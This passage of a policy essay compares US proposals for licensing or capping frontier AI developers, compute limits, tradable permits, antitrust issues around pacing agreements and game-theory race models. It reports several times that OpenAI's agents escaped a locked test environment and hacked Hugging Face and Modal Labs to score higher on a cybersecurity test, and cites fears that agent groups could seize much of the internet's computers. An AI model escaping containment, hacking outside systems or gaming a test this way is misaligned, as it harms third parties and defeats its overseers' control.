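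OpenAI's blueprint would require a federal evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, would examine each model and recommend safeguards, but could not approve or block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. A private auditor would check each large developer once a year. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that how well the requirement works would depend on CAISI's ability to keep up with new models. The institute also questions whether the country needs a market of private assessors for roughly five frontier developers, since government assessors might be faster and more independent.

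Anthropic has moved towards a weaker rule. Its June framework would have let the government block or reverse releases that failed testing. By November it had given members of Congress a draft bill. According to Baker Botts, the bill would let only the Department of Commerce act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt its release or use. The department would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Outside evaluators would register with the department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The June version was close to a license for release, while the draft imposes duties and lets a court stop a model in an emergency.

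In July, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body that would review AI models before release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares his plan to FINRA, which the American securities industry funds to police its own brokers under federal supervision. The reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of selling a model, which would amount to a license for release.

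| Proposal | Which developers | What they must show | Who judges | Can the state stop training? | Is it a license? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Those above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | A safety plan that they follow; for the biggest, benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk | Assessors with a federal license | Yes, in an emergency | No |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Those building the most advanced systems | Compliance with the new department's rules | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Yes, through the initial pause and the ban on superintelligence | Yes, for deployment |
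| OpenAI's blueprint | Those with the most capable models | Federal test results before release, and a yearly audit | CAISI and private auditors | No | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Those with very large models and high AI revenue or research spending | Risk tests, a safety plan and public reports | Registered outside evaluators | No, though a judge can halt release or use | No |
| Hassabis's proposal | Those with frontier models | A review before release, voluntary at first | An industry-funded body under federal supervision | No such power described | Not at first |

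None of the five was law at the start of December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might get a floor vote in December. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The original bill would replace state laws on frontier safety, including stricter ones. Her version would replace only laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of AI systems that help build new models. A bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress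 ends in early January has to start again in the next one.

The new majorities don't make a license likely. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of leading models, and California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* quotes a clause under which nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing". If he vetoed a licensing bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at 259 or more in the House and 56 in the Senate, so even if all of them voted to override, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

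### Capping risk instead of companies

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed another kind of entry standard in 2026. It would rest on *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Assessors would estimate how much risk each company creates, and any number of companies could train AI systems as long as each stayed under a limit set by the government. The government would have to state openly how much risk it will accept.

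It also shows that the number of companies still matters under an entry standard. Suppose the standard allows each company at most a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent. With five companies at that limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 percent. With ten, it is about 9.6 percent, even though every company meets the standard.

The government could hold the total at 5 percent by cutting each company's limit to about half a percent when ten are training. That would make the rule partly a cap, because each new company would tighten the limit for the others, and a competitor's closure would make it easier for an applicant to qualify. If the government instead keeps each company's limit fixed, the total may rise as more companies qualify. Either choice requires estimates precise enough to tell 1 percent from half a percent.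 A later section examines whether safety tests can support that precision.

### What compliance costs a small company

Much of the cost of approval doesn't depend on the applicant's size, because every company needs lawyers, secure facilities, safety researchers and an assessor. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, technical staff and government contacts that a complex certification process would demand, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Even an open standard can leave a market with few companies. Anyone may apply to have a new airliner certified, yet Boeing and Airbus build nearly all the large ones, partly because of certification and partly because designing an airliner costs billions of dollars whatever the rules.

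As a hypothetical example, if meeting the standard cost $30 million a year, that would equal 10% of annual spending for a company that spends $300 million and 0.2% for one that spends $15 billion.

| | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $300 million | $15 billion |
| Compliance bill as a share of budget | 10% | 0.2% |
| Share if the government pays three-quarters of the small company's bill | 2.5% | 0.2% |
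| Share if the law exempts the small company | 0% | 0.2% |

The small company gives up a tenth of its budget, which is fifty times the share the large company gives up. If both hire equally good engineers and pay the same prices for chips, the small one has noticeably less left to spend on its model.

In the example, a $22.5 million annual subsidy of the kind Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowers the small company's share to 2.5 percent, still more than twelve times the large company's. A subsidy keeps the safety conditions the same for everyone, but it requires the government to pay private companies to compete in a business it considers dangerous. OpenAI would give grants to the organizations that assess developers. If that lowered the price of an assessment, small applicants would benefit without receiving public money themselves.

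The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act prefer tiered duties. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin argues that tying the duties to heavy spending on AI lets smaller companies build technology instead of dealing with red tape. The small company above spends $900 million over three years, just under the bill's threshold for large developers, so it would be exempt from the plan, the audit and the registration. But tiers make costs jump at the threshold. A company spending $330 million a year stays below $1 billion over three years. If it spends $340 million a year and has enough revenue, it crosses the threshold, and the extra $10 million of spending adds $30 million in compliance costs.

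Tiers also weaken the main argument for an entry standard, because a test of size doesn't measure conduct. The FRONTIER Act counts a developer as large only if its spending and revenue are both high enough. A company that spent $5 billion on training but sold nothing would not have to write a safety plan or hire an auditor. It would have to report serious incidents, and to publish a report on a model only if it deployed that model. The secretary could still issue an emergency order against it, but might not know that one was needed. Anthropic's June framework avoids this gap because it covers any company that has a large model and either high revenue or high research spending.

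For the very largest models, a better reply is that the bill is small next to the cost of training. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that training a single model would cost $1 billion by 2027. A $30 million bill would add 3 percent to that, and a company that couldn't afford the bill couldn't afford the training either. The objection is stronger where the threshold is low. ControlAI's threshold of 10^25 operations would cover cheaper models, for which the same bill would be a much larger share of the cost.

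Delay could hurt a small company more than the cost of compliance. The company in the example spends $25 million a month, so waiting four months for a decision costs it $100 million, more than three times its yearly compliance bill. The large company can sell its existing models while it waits. A compliance subsidy or a cheaper assessment doesn't make up for the lost time.

A deadline for the regulator would help, but the one in OpenAI's blueprint lets an unexamined model through when officials miss it. American drug regulators once had a similar problem, because a 1938 law gave them only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Congress extended the limit to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad. A licensing law could instead entitle developers to a refund of fees or to compensation when officials miss a deadline, while still barring the model's release until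 the review is finished.

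## The case against licensing, and for limiting training instead of companies

Some critics reject both a developer cap and an entry standard. One group thinks the government should not license AI training at all. Another thinks it should limit how much or how fast companies train AI, but not how many companies there are.

### Why licensing might not work

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against licenses soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They point out that a criminal can train a model without a license. To catch him, the government would have to watch data centers, and more of them every year, because the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling. An image-recognition model cost 44 times less to train in 2019 than an equally good one had in 2012. Falcon, one of the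 best open language models at the time of the paper, took 384 chips and 60 days to train, which comes to about $800,000 at $1.44 an hour per chip, the lowest price they quote.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that licensing would gain a few years at most. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball expects costs to fall even faster, with any given ability costing about a tenth as much after a year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $1 million in three years. A regulator who left the threshold at 10^26 operations would miss a growing number of dangerous models, and one who kept lowering it would end up inspecting universities and small businesses.

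Supporters of licensing can reply that a few years would be valuable if developers used them to build defenses. A license can also be useful even if it doesn't stop criminals, because law-abiding companies can cause harm too. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI would presumably have applied for a license if the law had required one.

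Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that relying on a few models creates risks. If thousands of apps run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, they can all reject the same person. A few companies would decide what chatbots may discuss, and could influence the opinions of millions of people. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have a diverse group of academics, companies and nonprofits build and test the best models.

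This argument is stronger against a cap than against an entry standard, since ten companies could all meet a standard. Many apps can also come to depend on one model without any licensing law, and Narayanan and Kapoor say this had already happened with GPT-3.5. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* again opposed restricting who can build powerful AI and argued for making society more resilient to misuse.

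### Private certification in exchange for legal protection

Ball agrees that no government could control all AI development, but he wants some oversight of the frontier. In his 2025 proposal, the government would authorize private certifiers, and developers could choose whether to seek certification. A certified developer would have to take more care than the law normally requires. In return, people harmed by someone who misused its model could not sue the developer for damages. Several certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly.

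Suppose a thief uses a model made by Juniper, the imaginary newcomer, to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital could normally sue Juniper for failing to take reasonable care, but if Juniper had a certificate, the hospital could sue only the thief. The hospital could presumably still sue Juniper if the company's own agents broke in during a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, because the protection covers misuse by customers.

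Juniper would join only if it expected to lose more in lawsuits than the certificate cost. If a certificate cost $30 million a year and Juniper expected to lose $50 million a year in court without one, joining would save it $20 million. If it expected to lose only $10 million, it would stay out and train anyway. Ball accepts that some companies would stay out, because he aims for "a modicum of order" rather than complete control.

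The main reply is that nobody can pay for a catastrophe afterwards. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than $1 trillion, so its expected loss is only $1 billion a year, and fear of lawsuits would justify only a tenth of the spending on prevention that the danger does. If the disaster killed most of the population, there might be no lawsuits at all.

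This reply is aimed mostly at people who would rely on lawsuits alone. Ball wouldn't, because his certifiers would check a developer's precautions before anything went wrong. But his reward for joining, protection from damages, is weakest for the greatest dangers, because a company gains nothing from protection against damages beyond the amount that would bankrupt it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects to giving companies legal protection in exchange for accepting regulation. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that obeying AI regulation should not protect a company from liability, and that liability alone would not make AI safe. He wants both regulation and liability. But if Ball's proposal dropped the legal protection, developers would have little reason to volunteer, so Amodei's version would have to be compulsory.

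### Slowing everyone down

By July 2026 Ball was working at OpenAI, and he was one of more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies who signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Ball said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for one would be negligent.

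*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed an open letter by lab employees. About 10 percent of Anthropic's staff signed it, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google and DeepMind. The letter says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Capping the number of developers at two or more would not remove that pressure. A *common rule*, which limits pace or risk equally for every developer, might remove it however many developers there were. A later section tests this with formal models.

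In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the slowdown should begin, because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI and the Hugging Face attack suggested that developers could lose control of large groups of agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He believed that an extra year or two of safety research with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

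He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
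- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Amodei added detail in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists five proposals for legislation. The most unusual is a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. With a 90-day wait, a company that used each model to help build the next could complete at most four generations a year, even if its AI could design a successor overnight. The company could keep working with its older models during the wait, which might make the slowdown smaller.

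The other proposals include risk assessments before training and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further. These are much like the conditions of an entry standard. Amodei's plan therefore combines a speed limit with a safety test and doesn't cap the number of companies. He still rejects a full pause, mainly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

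The New Indian Express article argues that probably no one could enforce a speed limit between countries. Amodei compares such a limit to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles. But satellites could count missiles, and a data center training a better AI looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The article also cites the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where they were hard to detect. Evaluators inside American companies could solve much of this problem in the United States, since they could see what the computers were doing. China would have to admit similar evaluators before Americans could trust its promises.

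### Limiting the size of training runs

A government could instead limit the size of each training run, which is easier to measure than the speed of progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty that would do this. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned every training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing AI systems. The coalition would find the world's AI chips, track new ones and check how their owners used them.

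Hausenloy and colleagues chose the same ceiling but would exempt their consortium. Under MIRI's treaty, nobody could train above it. Even training DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, would have been illegal. Scher and colleagues reject licensing because they think nobody, including a regulator, knows how to align very advanced AI. If they are right, no company could honestly pass a safety test.

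Scher and colleagues also answer Narayanan and Kapoor's point about falling costs. Because better methods let developers do more with the same computation, the treaty would ban research that advances towards superintelligence. Inspectors would enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. This is close to the surveillance that Narayanan and Kapoor feared, and it would cover researchers as well as data centers. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up useful AI and the American lead, might have to last for decades, and has too little political support today. They estimate that an American pause without China might gain only about six months.

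A developer cap limits how many companies may train frontier models, while these proposals limit the training that anyone may do. Under a cap of three, each company could legally train ten times as much next year. If the law instead limited the size of each training run, a hundred companies could train, but none could build a very large model. The table compares four simple rules, each used alone. The last, a fixed yearly total, is not part of Amodei's plan or MIRI's.

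| Rule | Number of companies | Size of each run | Total training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer cap of three | At most three | No limit | No limit |
| 90-day wait between generations | No limit | No limit | No limit, though each company advances more slowly |
| Ceiling of 10^24 operations per run | No limit | 10^24 | No limit |
| Fixed total of 10^28 operations a year | No limit | 10^28 | 10^28 |

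### A fixed total with tradable permits

To control air pollution, governments have set a limit on the total, issued permits that add up to it, and let companies buy and sell the permits. A government could do the same for AI. It might allow 10^28 operations of frontier training a year and issue 100 permits for 10^26 operations each. Juniper would need three permits for its run of 3 × 10^26. If it found a way to train the same model with 2 × 10^26, it could sell the third permit.

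The law would fix the total number of permits but leave the number of developers open. One company might buy all 100, or twenty companies might buy five each. If Vipra and Korinek are right that the market tends towards natural monopoly, a single company might well outbid the rest. The government could prevent this by forbidding any company to hold more than 20 percent of the permits. At least five companies would then have to take part for all the permits to be used, or twenty if the limit were 5 percent. Unlike a developer cap, which sets a maximum number of companies, a limit on holdings works more like a minimum.

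A fixed total of permits still resembles a cap on companies, because a newcomer could enter more cheaply if an existing company closed and its permits went on sale. But a newcomer willing to pay enough could also enter while every rival was still training.

Training permits differ from pollution permits because the danger depends on how the computation is divided. A ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whichever factory emits it. But one training run of 10^28 operations would probably produce a more dangerous model than a hundred runs of 10^26, and a fixed total allows either. The government would therefore also need a limit on each run, like MIRI's but perhaps higher. It would also have to shrink the total as training methods improved, or the same number of permits would allow more dangerous models every year.

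It is unclear whether anyone has worked out such a market for AI training in detail. Selling the permits would raise many of the same problems as selling places under a cap, which a later section covers.

### Is agreed pacing a cartel?

Companies that slow down together can save a lot of money. Suppose five companies each spend $20 billion a year on training, mainly to avoid falling behind the others. If they all agreed to halve their spending, each would save $10 billion without losing customers to the others. They would gain even if AI were perfectly safe, so their enthusiasm for pacing is poor evidence that it is needed. The American Conservative suspects that this is the real motive, since a slowdown would let unprofitable companies cut spending without fear of being overtaken. It compares Amodei's plan to a Depression-era proposal, promoted by the president of General Electric, for trade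 associations that would keep prices high.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race, and he questions whether the industry should police itself. The American Conservative also doubts that the evaluators would be independent, because Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

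The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction of this kind, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Amodei wants the government to grant a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the waiver a pretext for building a cartel.

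David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports his view that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the end, and that the law already protects them. This argument depends on how likely the catastrophe is, because a judge who thought it remote would see only an agreement among companies to produce less.

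Cooperation on safety is easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement on speed. Officials said in 2014 that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests this as a model for AI. But the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it. OpenAI says it needs no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but those talks appear to be about cooperation, not a slowdown. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let companies share information about threats such as loss of control. The bill as described would not cover agreements on pace.

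Even an agreement on safety standards can hold safety back. European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion, according to Clubic. AI companies could similarly treat a common safety standard as a maximum and agree not to exceed it.

The best answer to the cartel charge is to have legislators set the pace. Amodei, quoted in The American Conservative, says the most effective method is to regulate all American frontier companies, because that would also bind those unwilling to cooperate. The companies could not agree among themselves to relax such a law, though they could still lobby for a version that kept newcomers out. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei says Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow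 frontier companies down. A waiting period for only the most advanced models would do that and give smaller companies time to catch up. If the government instead gave free training permits to today's developers, Juniper would have to buy its permits from its own competitors.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, endorsed pacing but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would protect the public from some misuse, but customers would get weaker products, as they might under a cartel, while the companies kept racing in private. Withholding abilities also would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came mostly from a model OpenAI had not released.

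## Does having fewer developers make AI safer?

No government has capped the number of AI developers, so most of the evidence about the effects of a cap comes from game theory. Researchers specify what each developer wants, assume that each responds to the others, and calculate how fast they would develop AI and how much risk they would take. These models can show which assumptions would make fewer developers safer, but not whether those assumptions are true.

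### The first model of an AI race

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, a number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster.

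The model also includes *enmity*, which measures how much a team dislikes losing to a rival. At zero, a team is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own. At the maximum, it thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, suggests that enmity might be below the maximum because arriving first may not be a great advantage, or because a disaster might damage the wider economy that every company depends on.

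Suppose enmity is at its maximum and everyone knows everyone's ability. If the best team has an ability of 0.9 and the second has 0.6, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.3. If it chose more, the second team could win by cutting its own safety to almost nothing. At a safety level of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If a third team enters with an ability of 0.8, the gap between the top two shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent. A newcomer far better than everyone else could widen the gap, but adding teams shrinks it on average. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap is a third with two teams, a quarter with three and a sixth with five.

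There is an exception when each team knows only its own ability. If enmity is also at its maximum, each team does best by setting its safety level to its ability divided by the number of teams, up to a limit of 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

| Highest possible ability | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| 3 | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

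In the first two rows, more teams means more danger. In the last row, differences in ability are so large that a strong team can be completely safe and still win. Adding teams then reduces the danger, because the winner is more likely to be a strong one. But this happens only where disaster is already rare. *Racing to the precipice* therefore says in its abstract only that extra teams "can increase" the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. If safety tests take months and the leading companies are only weeks apart, AI is closer to the first row than the last.

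### Racing towards a loss

If the government closed two of the five American developers, their chips and engineers would probably go to the other three. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study an industry with a fixed pool of such resources. Each company divides its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes disaster less likely but delays AGI. They find that splitting the pool among more companies moves resources from safety to speed. As a made-up example, three companies with $100 billion between them might spend $60 billion on speed, while ten companies with the same total might spend $80 billion. With ten companies, AGI would arrive sooner and be more dangerous.

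They also find that when the number of companies exceeds a critical level, each expects to lose from AGI but races anyway, whereas with fewer companies each expects to gain. Dziuda explains that a company that stayed out of the race would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

Suppose five companies race for a $100 billion prize. There is a 60 percent chance that the AI turns out badly, in which case every company loses $50 billion, including any that dropped out. A racing company has an 8 percent chance of winning safely, worth $8 billion on average, and an expected loss of $30 billion from a bad outcome, so it expects to lose $22 billion. If it dropped out and the chance of a bad outcome fell only to 55 percent, it would expect to lose $27.5 billion. It therefore stays in, although all five would be better off if nobody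 raced.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which companies invest as fast as they can in a project they expect to lose money on. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, the size of the shared disaster is supposed to hold everybody back. The paper's remedies don't require fewer companies. One is to make developers legally liable for unsafe AI, which it finds can discourage them even when the risk is existential. Another is to share the prize, so that less depends on finishing first.

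Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do give some support to a cap. They conclude that consolidation can improve welfare "in some environments", and the critical size helps explain why it doesn't in all of them. Giving each company more resources always speeds up AGI. In a market below the critical size, it also makes AGI safer, because companies spend some of the extra resources on safety, but in a market above that size it makes AGI more dangerous. So if five developers became three and each had more chips, the effect would depend partly on whether three was below the critical size, and nobody knows what that size is for the real industry.

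UChicago Harris reports that Dziuda favors limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain. In the same model, if one company can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. A cautious government project could have a similar effect, even though it would add a developer.

### One more month

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the question quantitatively. His model covers a *takeoff period*, during which AI speeds up AI research. The period starts with an AI system that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that is better than human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Five percent goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. A catastrophe caused by any developer ruins them all.

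Gan measures the total danger over the period as a *cumulative hazard*, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a probability of 75 percent means a hazard of about 1.39. The *value of a month*, V, is how much H would fall if the period lasted one month longer. If V is 8.3 percent, an extra month lowers H by 0.083, from 1.39 to about 1.30, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 73 percent.

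Suppose Juniper, the imaginary newcomer, is now one of N equal developers and is deciding whether to take another month. It weighs one benefit against two drawbacks.

Juniper's delay reduces the industry's total hazard, but by only V/N in the main version of the model, where each developer causes 1/N of the hazard.

The first cost is that Juniper gets its profits a month later, which lowers their value by the monthly discount rate, r. Gan sets r at 0.25 percent.

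The second cost is that waiting lowers a developer's chance of winning. Every surviving developer has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. How much a head start matters is measured by κ (kappa). At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. When all N developers are level, each has a 1/N chance of the prize, and waiting a month lowers Juniper's chance by about κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying that by Π gives Juniper's expected loss. Its expected wealth is B + Π/N, so the loss as a share of its wealth is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π (not 3.14) is Π/(Π + NB), the prize as a share of the industry's total value.

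Juniper takes the extra month if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

or, after multiplying both sides by N, if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

A month of delay is worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds the right-hand side. Under a common rule that makes all developers wait together, the right-hand side is only r. The developers then take into account all the danger they avoid, and none loses ground to the others.

Gan assumes that the prize is worth three times the basic business, so π is 3/(3 + N). With two developers, π is 0.6 and the hurdle is 2 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 1 × 0.6, or 5.0 percent a month. The table gives the results for more than two developers.

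| Developers | Nr | κ(N − 1)π | Hurdle, per month | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Adding a fifth developer doesn't change the last three columns, because four developers already put everything except their safety share into capability. In this model, then, cutting today's five American developers to three would lower the risk from 81 percent to 75 percent, and cutting them to two would lower it to 53 percent. With a single developer, the formula reduces to r, the same hurdle as under a common rule.

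Gan also tests policies that leave the number of developers at three.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| One developer almost stops, while the other two respond as they like | 57% |
| All three must give a quarter of their computing power to safety | 53.6% |
| A common rule that delays the end of takeoff by at most 12 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on the delay | 6% |

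Requiring all three developers to spend a quarter of their computing power on safety, a condition an entry standard could include, has almost the same effect as removing one of them. The effect isn't larger because the developers respond by racing harder, shifting computing power from serving customers to capability research until that research uses the other three-quarters.

The common rule looks far better than a cap of two, but most of its advantage comes from allowing an extremely long delay. To reduce the risk to 6 percent, developers cut capability research to 0.06 percent of their computing power and takeoff lasts 69 months, which is close to a pause of several years. If politicians would accept only one year of delay, the risk is 47 percent under the common rule and 53 percent under the cap of two. The common rule would still be slightly safer, and no developer would have to close.

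Developers would also slow down if arriving first brought no reward. With three developers and a prize that did not depend on arrival dates, the chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent. A government could reduce the reward for arriving first by taxing or sharing the winner's profits. Developers could also remove the advantage of speed by publishing every discovery immediately, which in Gan's model has the same effect as a common rule. In practice they would probably publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign competitors would read whatever they published.

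### What the numbers rest on

Gan presents his figures as a scenario, not as estimates. The 75 percent risk, the 18-month takeoff and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which proposed the safety-case regime described earlier. Gan assumed that three developers would spend half their computing power on capability, and set κ to produce that split. The 75 percent risk with three developers is therefore an input, and the only results are the changes that follow when developers leave or join, or when a rule binds them.

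If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk of catastrophe, three racing developers produce that full risk, and a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are only 5 to 10 percent. The scenario does not hold at that level, because below about 11.8 percent no value of κ makes three developers choose to spend half their computing power on capability. It also does not hold if takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months.

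In the model, delay helps only because safety researchers learn something in the meantime. If they learned nothing, a slower takeoff would just mean more months with dangerous systems in use, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

Another important assumption is that three developers moving at the same speed create no more danger than two. Each one simply carries a smaller part of a fixed total. This is hard to square with the urn argument, in which every additional developer is another chance for something to go wrong. Gan therefore tries a second version, in which each developer carries a fixed amount of hazard, however many others there are. The hurdle becomes

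3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π.

The hurdle is 7.5 percent a month with two developers, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. It falls after the third developer because the prize is a smaller share of the industry's value when more businesses compete for it. Each developer may then do less capability research. But there are more developers, and total risk still rises with each one added in Gan's calculations, which cover one to five developers. He does not prove that this must always happen.

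So in this version, if each company slowed down after a fifth entered, it would be wrong to conclude that the industry had become safer. A limit on each company's speed would need tightening as more companies entered, like the limit on each company's risk discussed earlier.

### Companies that hold back

Developers in these models are too hasty. In other models they can also be too slow, or restrain each other without any law.

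*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two companies that may each release an AI product now or later. The product might be unsafe. A company that waits can run imperfect private tests, while releasing the product reveals whether it is safe. The first company to release wins more customers, and a company can later withdraw a product that turns out to be unsafe.

When releasing first brings a large advantage, both companies may release too early. This is more likely if their technologies are similar, because then both products are probably safe whenever one is, and the first to release would keep its advantage. But similar technologies can also lead to what Choi and colleagues call insufficient entry, because Juniper can wait for its rival to take the risk and learn from what happens. The rival can reason the same way, so neither releases, even though releasing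 both products at once might earn them more. As the chance that the product is unsafe rises, the companies go from releasing too early to holding back too much, until the danger is so great that waiting is best for both.

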